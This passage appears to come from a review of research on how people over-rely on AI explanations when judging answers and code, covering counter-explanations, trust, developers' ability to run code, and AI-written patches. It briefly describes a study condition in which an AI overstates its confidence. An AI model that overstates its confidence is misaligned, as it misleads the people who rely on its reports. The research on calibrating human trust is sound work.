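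Counter-explanations helped less when participants saw them on every problem. With an AI that overstated its confidence, participants did worse when trust was high if they saw counter-explanations every time than if they saw none. People may stop reading a warning that always appears, which is a concern for review tools that attach the same caveats to every comment.

In one of the science-question settings, making people with high trust wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced overreliance, so some of the benefit of counter-explanations may come from slowing people down. The method would be hard to use in code review because it depended on people reporting their trust after learning the right answer, and a developer may not learn for months whether a review comment was right. The researchers also tried to estimate trust from behavior alone, but the estimates weren't accurate enough.

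### When the reader can run the code

Palod and colleagues chose problems that most of their participants could not solve. Developers can often run the code they are judging, so the study may exaggerate how much explanations influence them. The participants' ratings of each problem support this. When they said they knew the answer, they judged 80% of the AI's answers accurately without an explanation and between 62% and 79% with one. When they said they couldn't solve the problem, the figures were 47% without an explanation and between 51% and 59% with one. Some of these groups were very small, but explanations seem to have helped only people who couldn't check the answer themselves.

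But developers who can run code don't always do so. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) describes three programmers who submitted wrong AI-written solutions without noticing the error. One had not run the code, and the researchers concluded that all three had examined too little of its behavior. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues also took shortcuts when checking an agent's code.

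In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers could see both the function and the assertion, but their experience and access to the code did not make wrong assertions easy to recognize. If the programmers accepted every incorrect assertion they misjudged, their false trust was about 41%. That is similar to the figure for the people judging exam answers, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

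The general results probably apply better to some claims than to others. Results from people who couldn't verify an answer are a poor guide when a model names an input that crashes a function, because a developer can try that input. They are more relevant when a model claims that a function is safe or that reorganized code behaves as before, because no single run can confirm such claims. Many patches have the same problem. AutoSD's four wrong patches all passed the test that had originally failed, so a developer who ran only that test would still have had to judge them by reading the code and the explanation.
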